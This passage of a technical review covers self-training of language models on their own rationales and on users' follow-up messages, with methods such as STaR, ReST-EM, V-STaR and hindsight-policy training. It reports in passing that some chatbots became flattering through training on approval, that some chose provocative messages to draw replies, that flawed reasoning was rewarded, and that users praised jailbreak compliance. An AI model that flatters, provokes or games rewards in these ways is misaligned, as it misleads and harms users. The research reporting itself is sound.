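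On GSM8K, rationalization added almost nothing, supplying rationales for only 0.5% of the training problems. Zelikman and colleagues also capped the training steps to keep the run from taking too long. The 10.7% accuracy is very low by current standards, since open models smaller than GPT-J now solve more than 80% of these problems.

Zelikman and colleagues also tested whether the rationales had improved. They took 50 CommonsenseQA questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR, and asked 20 online workers to rank three rationales for each of ten questions: one from before STaR, one from after, and one written by a person. The workers were 30% more likely to rank STaR's rationale above the earlier one (p = 0.039). They were also 74% more likely to prefer it to the human one, but many of the human rationales were careless, and Zelikman and colleagues don't claim that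 the model had reached human level. The workers judged how well each rationale justified an answer they had already been given, which doesn't establish that the rationale was a good way of finding that answer.

### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

STaR assumes that rationales that lead to correct answers are better than those that don't. That is probably true on average, but the assumption is weaker when it is easy to get the right answer by luck.

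Suppose a model can reason its way to the answer on 400 of 1,000 questions and guesses at random on the other 600. If the answers are large numbers, almost no guess succeeds, so nearly every rationale the trainer keeps is sound. With five options per question, 120 guesses succeed, so 120 of the 520 kept rationales, or 23%, are worthless. With yes/no questions, 300 of the 700 kept rationales, or 43%, are worthless. If a weaker model can solve only 100 of the questions, the worthless share rises to 64% with five options and 82% with two. Zelikman and colleagues say that STaR struggles with yes/no decisions, and they leave open the problem of how to filter out bad reasoning. They also note that on CommonsenseQA, crude tricks such as matching similar words raise the success rate from 20% to about 30% without any reasoning.

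Their appendix collects rationales that passed the filter but shouldn't have. For a question about where a small dog is likely to be barking up after a squirrel has run to its home, the model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs, and therefore the answer is "tree". For a question about what someone might get from learning about science, it justified "increased knowledge" only by saying that learning about science would increase knowledge. Each of these rationales went into the training set with the same weight as a good one. In a more recent case, from *ContextRL* (2026), a model chose the right option in a question about magnets after misreading two south poles, which repel, as a pair that attracts.

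Drawing more samples makes it more likely that a model reaches the right answer by chance. With ten random guesses at a five-option question, the probability that at least one is right is 89%. Zelikman and colleagues tried replacing rationalization with sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the model choose less probable tokens more often. At temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, they found many more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models were consistently worse than STaR without rationalization. The scratchpads also gradually became meaningless.

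Stronger models make the same kind of mistake. *FAPO* (2025) reports flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the correct solutions from various language models. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) tested the effect of removing such solutions. In the first round, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open reasoning model, wrote about 60,000 solutions to GSM8K problems, of which 46,836 had the right answer. A program then recalculated the arithmetic in each one, looked for quantities that changed without explanation, and rejected impossible values such as a negative number of people. About 34% of the solutions with right answers failed.

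The model's accuracy started at 80.5%. Training on every solution with a right answer raised it to 86.6% in the third round, but it slipped to 85.8% by the fifth. When the model trained only on solutions that passed the extra checks, accuracy reached 91.0% in the fifth round and was still improving. Without any filter, accuracy fell to 73.2%.

The 34% is a rough estimate of how much of the reasoning was actually bad. The program allows up to a fifth of a solution's calculations to be wrong and passes the arithmetic of any solution in which it finds no calculations, so it misses some errors. It also tracks quantities by matching their names, so it could flag a "total" that changes for a good reason, although Zhang's manual audit of rejected solutions put such false alarms below 4%. The model trained with the extra checks wrote out more of its arithmetic than the others, which may account for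 some of its lead. The result comes from one small model on one kind of problem, but it is fairly direct evidence that flawed solutions with right answers can make training less effective.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a solution with a correct answer but invalid reasoning is a false positive only if the reward is supposed to reflect valid reasoning. A trainer who wants only correct answers may not mind how the model found them, at least until the same reasoning fails on another problem.

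### Sampling many solutions

The next methods dropped rationalization and sampled many solutions to each question, which is what had failed with GPT-J.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, called their version rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They first trained the model on GSM8K's human-written solutions, so even the reasoning had labels at the start. The model then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem at a temperature of 0.7. They discarded solutions with wrong answers or calculations, kept one for each distinct list of equations, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on these together with the human solutions.

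LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, while the 33-billion-parameter version did not improve. The larger model solved the training problems in nearly 89 of every 100 attempts, but its solutions varied little. It produced 2.8 distinct solutions per problem, compared with 5.3 for the smaller model. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the number of different correct solutions matters more than the total number. When they pooled solutions from several models, LLaMA-7B reached 49.3%. Part of that gain is distillation, because some of those models were larger than LLaMA-7B.

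Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, repeated the process over several rounds with Google's PaLM 2 models. Their method, ReST-EM, takes its name from expectation-maximization, a standard procedure that alternates between estimating something hidden and fitting a model to the estimate. The estimation step defines a target distribution:

$$q(y \mid x) \propto r(x, y)\; p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)$$

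Here $y$ is a whole solution, $r$ is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and $p_{\theta_t}$ is the current model. Suppose the model writes correct solution A with probability 20%, correct solution B with probability 5%, and wrong solutions the rest of the time. The target gives A 80% and B 20%. This target is the same as the best policy under a KL penalty when $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. In the fitting step, the trainer samples solutions, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the original model on them, which moves it towards the target. If B reaches the right number through a mistake, the target still raises its probability from 5% to 20%.

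Singh and colleagues sampled 32 solutions for each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64 for each in APPS, a set of programming tasks with tests. They kept at most ten per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate. Accuracy on new problems rose by about 6 percentage points on both. On MATH, the largest model reached 41.9% after three rounds. Collecting three times as many solutions in a single round gave 40.3%, so repeating the process helped somewhat. On APPS, almost all the gain came in the first round. The second round made the model worse on new problems, even as its accuracy on the training problems kept rising. APPS had 2,342 training problems, about a third as many as MATH.

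Training on the model's own solutions worked better than training on human ones when each set had one solution for each of the same 5,000 or so problems. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model's solutions are easier to learn from because they are closer to what it would write anyway. They also compared restarting from the original model with continuing from the latest one. The two did about equally well on APPS, but the restarted model did much better on a separate set of programming tasks.

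Singh and colleagues disagree with Zelikman and colleagues about where bad reasoning comes from. They report that rationalization substantially increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning, while sampling at a temperature of 0.7 worked well. Their trials of rationalization were preliminary, and they give no figures. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that PaLM 2 was far better at reasoning than GPT-J. Sampling many attempts from a strong model will produce some with correct reasoning, whereas most of the extra right answers from a weak model are luck.

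### Learning from the failures

These methods all discard wrong solutions. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, used them to train a second model, a verifier that ranks solutions. A pair for the sorting request would consist of a function that passes the tests and one that crashes on an empty list. The verifier $V$ starts as a copy of a fine-tuned model $G$, and training lowers this loss:

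$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{V(y^+ \mid x)}{G(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{V(y^- \mid x)}{G(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the correct solution, $y^-$ is the incorrect one, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the verifier raises the probability of the correct solution, relative to its starting value, by more than that of the incorrect one. This method, direct preference optimization, normally uses human preferences, but here the preferences come from tests and answer keys.

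The method ran for three rounds, with 16 solutions per problem in each round. Given a new problem, the trained system writes many solutions and returns the one the verifier gives the highest probability. With Llama 2 models and their coding versions, accuracy was 6 to 17 percentage points higher in mathematics and 4 to 12 points higher in coding than with earlier self-training and verifier methods.

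The comparison with self-training gives V-STaR an advantage, because V-STaR chose the best of 64 solutions while the self-trained models had one attempt. V-STaR also beat an ordinary verifier that chose from 64 solutions, which is better evidence that the repeated rounds helped. Hosseini and colleagues also tried using the verifier to pick which correct solutions to train on, to screen out those that were correct by luck, and found no substantial gain. They tested this only on short programming tasks.

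### Rewarding thoughts that help to predict text

Quiet-STaR removes the answer key. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues reasoned that ordinary text is full of unstated steps, such as those between the lines of a proof, and that a good rationale should make the next words easier to predict. During training, the model writes several short "thoughts" after every token of a document. Each thought $T_j$ gets a reward that depends on the words $X$ that actually come next:

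$$r_j = \log p(X \mid \text{text so far}, T_j) - \log \bar{p}(X \mid \text{text so far})$$

A thought's reward is the log probability of the true continuation after that thought, minus the log of the average probability over all the thoughts at that point. If the true continuation has a probability of 20% after one thought and 10% on average, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. Training makes thoughts with positive rewards more likely. In practice it leaves out negative rewards because they made training unstable. Thoughts early in training hurt predictions more than they help, so a small extra network learns how much each thought should change the prediction.

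The researchers trained Mistral 7B, another open model, on web pages about mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, although it had not been trained on either task and showed no reasoning before its answers. Training on general web text gave smaller gains, to 8.1% and 42.6%. The thoughts made little difference to predictions of the average token and helped mostly with hard ones. In a passage about making magnesium nitride, a thought that recalled the reaction between magnesium and nitrogen helped the model predict that the first step is to heat the metal. Writing a thought before every token takes a great deal of computation. In several runs, accuracy on the test tasks eventually started to fall.

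Later work applied similar rewards during pretraining. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) rewards the model when it reasons and then predicts the correct next token. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) bases its reward on comparing the model's prediction after a thought with that of a slowly updated copy that writes no thought. RLP raised a small Qwen3 model's average score on a set of mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9. After both models received the same further training with labels, RLP's lead shrank to 2.6 points.

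These methods don't need anyone to mark answers, but they treat the existing text as correct. This is reasonable for a textbook, but in a log of chatbot conversations, the text to be predicted may be a sorting function that crashes on an empty list. A thought that helped to predict the faulty code would earn a reward.

### From STaR to reinforcement learning with checked answers

STaR already approximates reinforcement learning, so moving to standard reinforcement learning was a small step. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) notes that STaR's objective is similar to those of two standard algorithms, REINFORCE and GRPO. Singh and colleagues explain that the main practical difference is when the samples are collected. STaR and ReST-EM collect a large batch from a fixed model, train on it and then collect again, while standard reinforcement learning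 keeps sampling from the latest model. GRPO also compares each solution with the others for the same question, so training makes failed solutions less likely instead of discarding them.

Khanna and colleagues applied a variant of STaR and then GRPO to their security alerts, using 388,336 alerts that people had labelled. A tuned prompt alone gave 72.0% accuracy on held-out alerts. The STaR variant raised this to 81.7%, and GRPO raised it to 87.7%. On alerts from a later week, the finished system scored 82.6%. An earlier prompt with rigid numerical thresholds had reached 87.5% on held-out alerts without any training, but the researchers rejected it because its rationales were of no use to security analysts. The trained system had about the same held-out accuracy as that prompt but gave more useful rationales.

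Reinforcement learning also has the problem of lucky answers. *FAPO* reports that flawed solutions with right answers help a model improve quickly early in training, when it can do little better. Later they hinder further improvement, because they still earn the same reward as sound solutions.

### Confidence after training on successes

A model that trains only on its successes never sees an example of a wrong solution marked as wrong. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, argue that this damages calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. They asked each model whether its own answer was correct and took the probability of "yes", as a share of "yes" and "no" together, as its confidence. They then sorted the answers into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and computed the expected calibration error over all $N$ answers:

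$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 60 are right, the error is 0.30.

Their remedy, EpiCaR, puts the failures back. In each round the model trains on its correct solutions, as in STaR, and also on a second task in which it reads one of its solutions, right or wrong, and answers "yes" or "no" to whether it is correct. The answer key supplies the labels for both tasks. After three rounds on MATH, the calibration errors were as follows:

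| Calibration error (lower is better) | Original model | After STaR | After EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

In Yeom and colleagues' results, STaR made calibration much worse in one model and slightly worse in two, and left the others about the same or a little better, although they describe the harm as consistent. Compared with STaR, EpiCaR improved calibration in the four larger models and worsened it in the two smallest. Its accuracy was slightly higher than STaR's in five of the six. All six models were also better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones with EpiCaR than with STaR, a skill separate from calibration.

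The level of confidence doesn't transfer well to other problems. On GSM8K, which is much easier than MATH, EpiCaR raised the calibration error of Qwen-3-8B from 0.215 to 0.364, although the model got 89% of the answers right. Confidence cannot go above 100%, so at that accuracy overconfidence can account for at most 0.11 of the error. The rest must come from the model having too little confidence in correct answers.

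## The user's next message as evidence about the last answer

STaR and its successors need reference answers, even if only final ones. Logged conversations have none, and the best substitute is usually the user's next message. Before using that message, a trainer has to work out whether it comments on the last answer, whether the user is right, and what a better answer would have been.

### What users write next

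*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts comments on a chatbot's answer into five types. One author read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, set aside those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 such comments in the remaining 223.

| Type of comment | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
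| Request for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Complaint with a correction | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Complaint without a correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

In the sorting conversation, the user's message about the empty list counts as a complaint with a correction because it gives information about the error, even though it doesn't include a fix. Users rarely praise a chatbot because praise, unlike a correction, doesn't help them get a better answer.

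Many follow-up messages make a new request rather than comment on the last answer. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. Excluding opening requests, about 55% made new requests, 36% retried an earlier request with some feedback, 7% repeated the request unchanged, and fewer than 2% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback made up 83% of user messages, perhaps partly because satisfied users had already left.

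Liu and colleagues labelled every follow-up in 109 conversations by hand, where earlier annotators had marked only some, and got much higher figures. In the 34 conversations chosen at random from WildChat, 30 of the second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. The other conversations came from LMSYS, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback in them, so they can't show how common feedback is in LMSYS generally. Overall, about 92% of the WildChat follow-ups contained feedback, against 45% in Jin and colleagues' count. The samples differ, but where each study drew the line between feedback and a new request probably matters too. For example, "Now make it sort in reverse" could be a new request or a hint that the first function did too little.

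A million conversations are too many to read by hand, and automatic detection of feedback has been weak. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral, an open model, which marked 134 passages as feedback in the hand-read sample. Only 58 were correct, and it missed 43 of the 101 real comments. Liu and colleagues wrote a better prompt for GPT-4o-mini and tested it on their fully labelled conversations. About 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, but it found only 36% of the feedback. When it also had to separate praise from complaints, only 26% of the messages it marked as praise were praise. Two people labelling the same conversations agreed far more often than chance, so the task isn't hopeless. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

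### Turning the message into a grade

The simplest way to use a follow-up is to count praise as positive feedback on the answer and a complaint as negative. Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned three models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human annotator preferred each new model to its starting version in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the starting versions had only been pretrained, so almost any set of competent chat answers would probably have helped. Some of the praised answers also came from much stronger models.

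Liu and colleagues tried the same idea on Vicuna-7B, already a chatbot, using a training method that accepts separate good and bad examples. Its MT-Bench score barely moved, from 6.09 to at most 6.15. On WildBench, a harder test built from real users' requests, its score fell from 26.0 to 24.3 with WildChat data and to 21.3 with LMSYS data. Mistral-7B, which started much lower, mostly improved.

Part of the problem is that users sometimes praise a model for going along with improper requests, as Liu and colleagues saw when they read the conversations. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get a model around its safety rules and used praise to encourage it. A trainer who rewarded these answers would teach the model to comply with harmful requests. Liu and colleagues also scored 1,000 prompts of each kind and found more toxic language in the ones that led to praise. The average difference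 was small, so most praise was not for going along with improper requests.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used cruder grades that don't require anyone to interpret the user's reply. They took 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a social chatbot, and graded them by whether the user replied at all, by whether the reply was long, or by whether it sounded happy. They trained a separate classifier to predict each grade from the conversation so far. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate messages and sent the one with the highest predicted grade. This didn't change BlenderBot's parameters, but the chosen messages show which kinds of message score well under each grade.

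| What counted as good | Wins minus losses against BlenderBot | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A reply of 5 words or more | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| A joyful reply of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Crowdworkers judged the wins and losses, and GPT-3.5 judged the content. Choosing messages that were likely to get any reply made controversial messages almost 50% more common, and the crowdworkers liked the results no better. Pang and colleagues suggest that provoking people can make them answer. Rewarding long replies from users produced the messages that crowdworkers liked most, but also more unfriendly ones. Rewarding joy in users' replies halved the controversial content, but a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious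 subjects that a user wants to discuss.

### Rewriting the answer that the user faulted

A grade discards most of what the user wrote. "It crashes on an empty list" and "I hate this" both become a zero. A trainer can keep the content by having a model rewrite the answer in the light of the complaint, then training on the pair. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a paper about steering a model towards one user's preferences, states the premise behind this as a formula:

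$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_u(Y_t, x) - R_u(Y_{t-1}, x) \,\big|\, \text{the message contains feedback}\big] > 0$$

Here $R_u$ is how satisfied user $u$ would be with a response to request $x$, and $Y_{t-1}$ and $Y_t$ are the responses before and after the user's message. The premise is that users' feedback improves responses on average. It can fail in a particular conversation because the model misunderstands the message, the message moves the task forward, or the user's goal has changed.

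Jin and colleagues built a method on this premise, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). It works as follows:

1. Find the follow-ups that try again with feedback.
2. Have the model rewrite its earlier answer using that feedback.
3. Score both versions with a reward model, discard rewrites that score below the original, and filter the rest for quality.
4. Train the model to prefer the rewrite, using direct preference optimization, the method that V-STaR used for its verifier. The prompt includes a summary of the user's preferences drawn from earlier conversations.

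The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's logged answers with ones that Llama wrote, to avoid training on OpenAI's output. The users' complaints were about ChatGPT's answers, so some may not fit the replacements.

OpenAI's o3 then judged the trained model's answers against ChatGPT's originals on new conversations. Llama's win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0%. However, a control in which Llama wrote new answers without seeing the complaint or its own first attempt reached 46.3%. The control therefore achieved about 14 of the 19.5 points of improvement without the user's feedback. On AlpacaEval, a general instruction-following test, the control scored 34.7 and the full method 35.2, both up from 20.9.

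The gain on users' conversations was 23.4 points when the reward model filtered the data, but only 2.5 points without the filter. Much of the outside information may therefore have come from the human preferences used to train the reward model rather than from the chat logs.

In a separate experiment on mathematics, simulated users pointed to a faulty step in each of 10,000 wrong solutions without correcting it. Training on the rewritten solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users were unusually reliable because people had already labelled every step of the solutions as right or wrong.

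Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps when a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, writes the new answers. These are their results with WildChat data:

| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to faulted requests, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
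| New answers to faulted requests, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint gave the best of the three results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, but the worst on WildBench, where Vicuna ended up below its starting score. With LMSYS data, the MT-Bench advantage appeared for Vicuna but not for Mistral. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are long and already clear. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely.

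Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the method of evaluation is at fault. They inserted errors into answers from o3, such as deleting the condition from a database command so that it erases every user, and had two models revise the answers. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% when simulated feedback explained the fix. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it. Even feedback that indicated only that something was wrong raised the rate by about 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen.

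Giving models real complaints from chat logs raised the share of problems they fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then picked out cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, and showed a stronger Gemini model both revisions without the complaint. This judge chose the fixed revision in 34% of Gemini Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen's. Judges tended to miss the same faults that the writing model had missed, and to favour improvements in style.

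The evidence for this is much better for the inserted errors than for the real complaints, because human checks agreed closely with the automatic verdicts on whether an inserted error had gone, but only slightly better than chance on the real complaints. The argument also doesn't fully explain Liu and colleagues' results. In one of their comparisons, the reward model was given the complaint but still preferred the answer written with feedback only 48% of the time on LMSYS and 44% on WildChat. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models, so they have shown only that complaints help a model revise an answer, not that they help train one.

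Another reason for caution is that a classifier labeled only 47.9% of real complaints as ones that should apply to everyone who makes the same request. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't wrong. Training a shared model on that complaint would lead it to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

### Comparing the model with its hindsight policy

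Kleine Buening and colleagues keep the original answer instead of rewriting it, and compute which parts the model would have been less likely to write if it had known how the user would reply.

They do this with the hindsight policy, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, o)$. It is the same model with the same parameters, but its prompt also contains the user's next message $o$ and an instruction to use that message as a guide. At each token $y_i$ of the original answer, they compare its ordinary probability, $p_i = \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$, with its hindsight probability, $q_i = \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})$:

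$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i$$

This number is the token's advantage. It is positive if knowing the message makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely.

The formula follows from trying to make the ordinary policy match the hindsight policy. Write $\pi(v)$ for the ordinary probability of token $v$ at some position, and $\bar\pi(v)$ for the hindsight probability, which training treats as a fixed target. The KL divergence between them is:

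$$D = \sum_v \pi(v) \log \frac{\pi(v)}{\bar\pi(v)}$$

Its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla D = \sum_v \nabla\pi(v) \log \frac{\pi(v)}{\bar\pi(v)} + \sum_v \nabla\pi(v)$$

The second sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, the rest becomes:

$$\nabla D = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi}\big[A(v)\, \nabla \log \pi(v)\big], \qquad A(v) = \log \frac{\bar\pi(v)}{\pi(v)}$$

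Reducing the divergence is therefore the same as reinforcement learning with a separate reward, $A(v)$, for each token. In practice, Kleine Buening and colleagues use only the token that appears in the answer, which gives the right gradient on average if the model itself wrote the answer.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the calculation for the first few tokens might be:

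| Token | Ordinary probability | Hindsight probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.13 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| water | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.29 |

The comma, where the answer should have stopped, gets nearly all of the penalty. Training makes a comma less likely at that point and the alternatives more likely, especially ending the reply. "YES" keeps a small positive score, whereas a single bad grade for the whole reply would have penalised it too. Scoring each token separately therefore helps with replies that are partly right. In the sorting function, the good lines could keep scores near zero, while the penalty would fall on the token that appears where the missing check should have begun.

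Kleine Buening and colleagues also show when the advantage of a whole response would track the user's hidden reward. They assume that users choose their next message according to that reward, so that $p(o \mid x, y) = p(o \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y, o)} / Z(x, y)$, where $Z$ makes the message probabilities add up to 1. They also assume that the model takes account of the message as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would. With $\pi(y)$ and $\bar\pi(y)$ now standing for the ordinary and hindsight probabilities of the whole response, this means that $\bar\pi(y)/\pi(y) = p(o \mid x, y)/p(o \mid x)$. Averaged over the messages the user might send, the advantage is then:

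$$\mathbb{E}_o\left[\log \frac{\bar\pi(y)}{\pi(y)}\right] = r(x, y) - \log Z(x, y)$$

Here $r(x, y)$ is the hidden reward averaged over the same messages.

They describe these assumptions as idealised, and the result is weaker than it looks. Because $Z$ depends on the response, one response can have a higher reward than another and still have a lower advantage. Taken literally, the Bayesian assumption also gives the wrong result for complaints. A complaint about empty lists is most likely to follow code that crashes on them, so a Bayesian who knew the complaint was coming would think such code *more* likely. The method avoids this because the prompt presents the message as guidance, and a model that follows instructions well then makes the faulty code less likely. This depends on how the model interprets the message, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

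### Training on WildChat conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small open models on their 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. Each cell gives the score before and after training.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
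| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

The one clear regression was Qwen3-4B's drop of 1.2 points on ArenaHard's hard prompts, which cover mathematics and coding. The same model had by far the largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval. Many of the Olmo gains were under half a point, which could easily be noise. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use a language model as judge, so higher scores may reflect style more than corrected errors.

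GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the logged answers, so the four models were learning from complaints about other models' text. Correcting for this would require the probabilities the GPT models assigned to their own tokens, which the logs don't include. The researchers trained without the correction and acknowledge that this biases the objective. Some of the penalties were probably for mistakes the four models would seldom have made.

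The gains don't seem to come from imitating the GPT models. When Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the same answers in the ordinary way, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. The choice of conversations mattered. WildFeedback keeps about 3% of WildChat, chosen because the users expressed dissatisfaction or asked for changes. When trained on randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead, Qwen3-8B scored 50.7 rather than 51.9 on AlpacaEval and 13.4 rather than 14.0 on hard prompts.

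### When the informed copy knows too much

Other researchers have applied the same idea to mathematics, showing the informed copy a full solution in place of a user's message. This can seriously damage a model's reasoning, as Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They gave a small reasoning model 100 problems that it usually got wrong. Without help, it solved 30%, wrote about 13,000 tokens per problem, and used words such as "wait" and "maybe" 182 times on average. With the solution in its prompt, it got 98% right in about 1,900 tokens and used those words about nine times, since it had little to be unsure about.

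Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on either 800 correct responses written unaided or 800 correct responses written with the solution in view. Accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided responses, and to 20.2% after training on the others. The model had learned to write as if it knew the answer, which stopped it from noticing when it was on the wrong track. Rationalization in STaR carries a similar risk. Kim and colleagues also tested an earlier algorithm, which Kleine Buening and colleagues had adapted to user messages. With full solutions, it lowered the model's AIME score by about 40%. In chemistry it had shortened answers and raised scores, perhaps because the problems there were less varied.

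Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that average accuracy across three mathematics competitions fell in all five reasoning models they trained this way, with drops ranging from less than 1 point to 6.4 points. They also separated the effect of the extra information from that of having a teacher. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when a larger model taught it without seeing the solution, but fell to 35.0% when the same teacher could see the solution. At points where the student reconsidered its approach, the teacher's scores favoured words such as "wait" if it had not seen the solution and penalised them if it had. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm than showing it a full solution. The harm appeared mainly when the models were allowed long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the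 trained models did about as well as before or better.

Some apparent gains may also have nothing to do with the extra information. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models, which can either answer directly or reason at length first. In one set-up, the student answered directly while its informed copy used the reasoning mode. After training, the students' average accuracy in reasoning mode had risen from 53.5% to 56.2%. When they removed the solution from the copy's prompt, accuracy still rose to 55.4%, so most of the improvement came from the difference in modes. Gains in their other experiments were small and limited to particular models and settings.

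Ordinary follow-ups may be fairly safe, because the harm grew with the amount of information and a complaint usually contains far less than a worked solution. A message that includes a complete working function is closer to a worked solution, and so more dangerous. Kleine Buening and colleagues capped answers at 2,048 tokens in training and did not test long competition problems, so their results do not settle the question.

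### Four difficult follow-ups

Suppose the user tests the sorting function on numbers stored as text, sees "10" come before "9", and complains that the function can't sort. The function is correct, because Python compares text one character at a time. A grade based on this complaint would mark correct code as bad. A rewrite might convert every item to a number, which would crash on a list of names. Jin and colleagues' filter would remove that rewrite only if the reward model detected the problem. With the hindsight policy, training changes little if the model identifies the user's mistake, because the two policies then nearly agree. If the model defers to the user instead, training makes the correct code less likely for everyone.

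A user who wants flattery poses a different problem, because the feedback accurately reports what that user likes. A grading system cannot distinguish praise for a flattering verdict on a bad novel from praise for a good answer, and at least one deployed chatbot has become more flattering through training on users' approval. The hindsight policy does not prevent this. In one experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a simulated user preferred short, casual replies. After 50 interactions, Qwen3-4B's new replies suited that user better than its old ones in over 85% of comparisons. Another simulated user disliked empty praise, but the algorithm does not favour that user over one who enjoys it. The researchers warn that the method cannot distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

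When the user leaves without replying, there is no complaint to guide a rewrite and no message to put in the hindsight prompt. Pang and colleagues' reply signal counts leaving as a bad grade, which would penalise the corrected sorting function even if it worked. Dropping these conversations is safer, but leaves only data from people who wrote back. Jin and colleagues have a second version of their method for this case, in which the model writes 64 candidate answers and a reward model ranks them using the summary of the user's past preferences. The evidence about the answer then comes from the reward model rather than the user's reaction.

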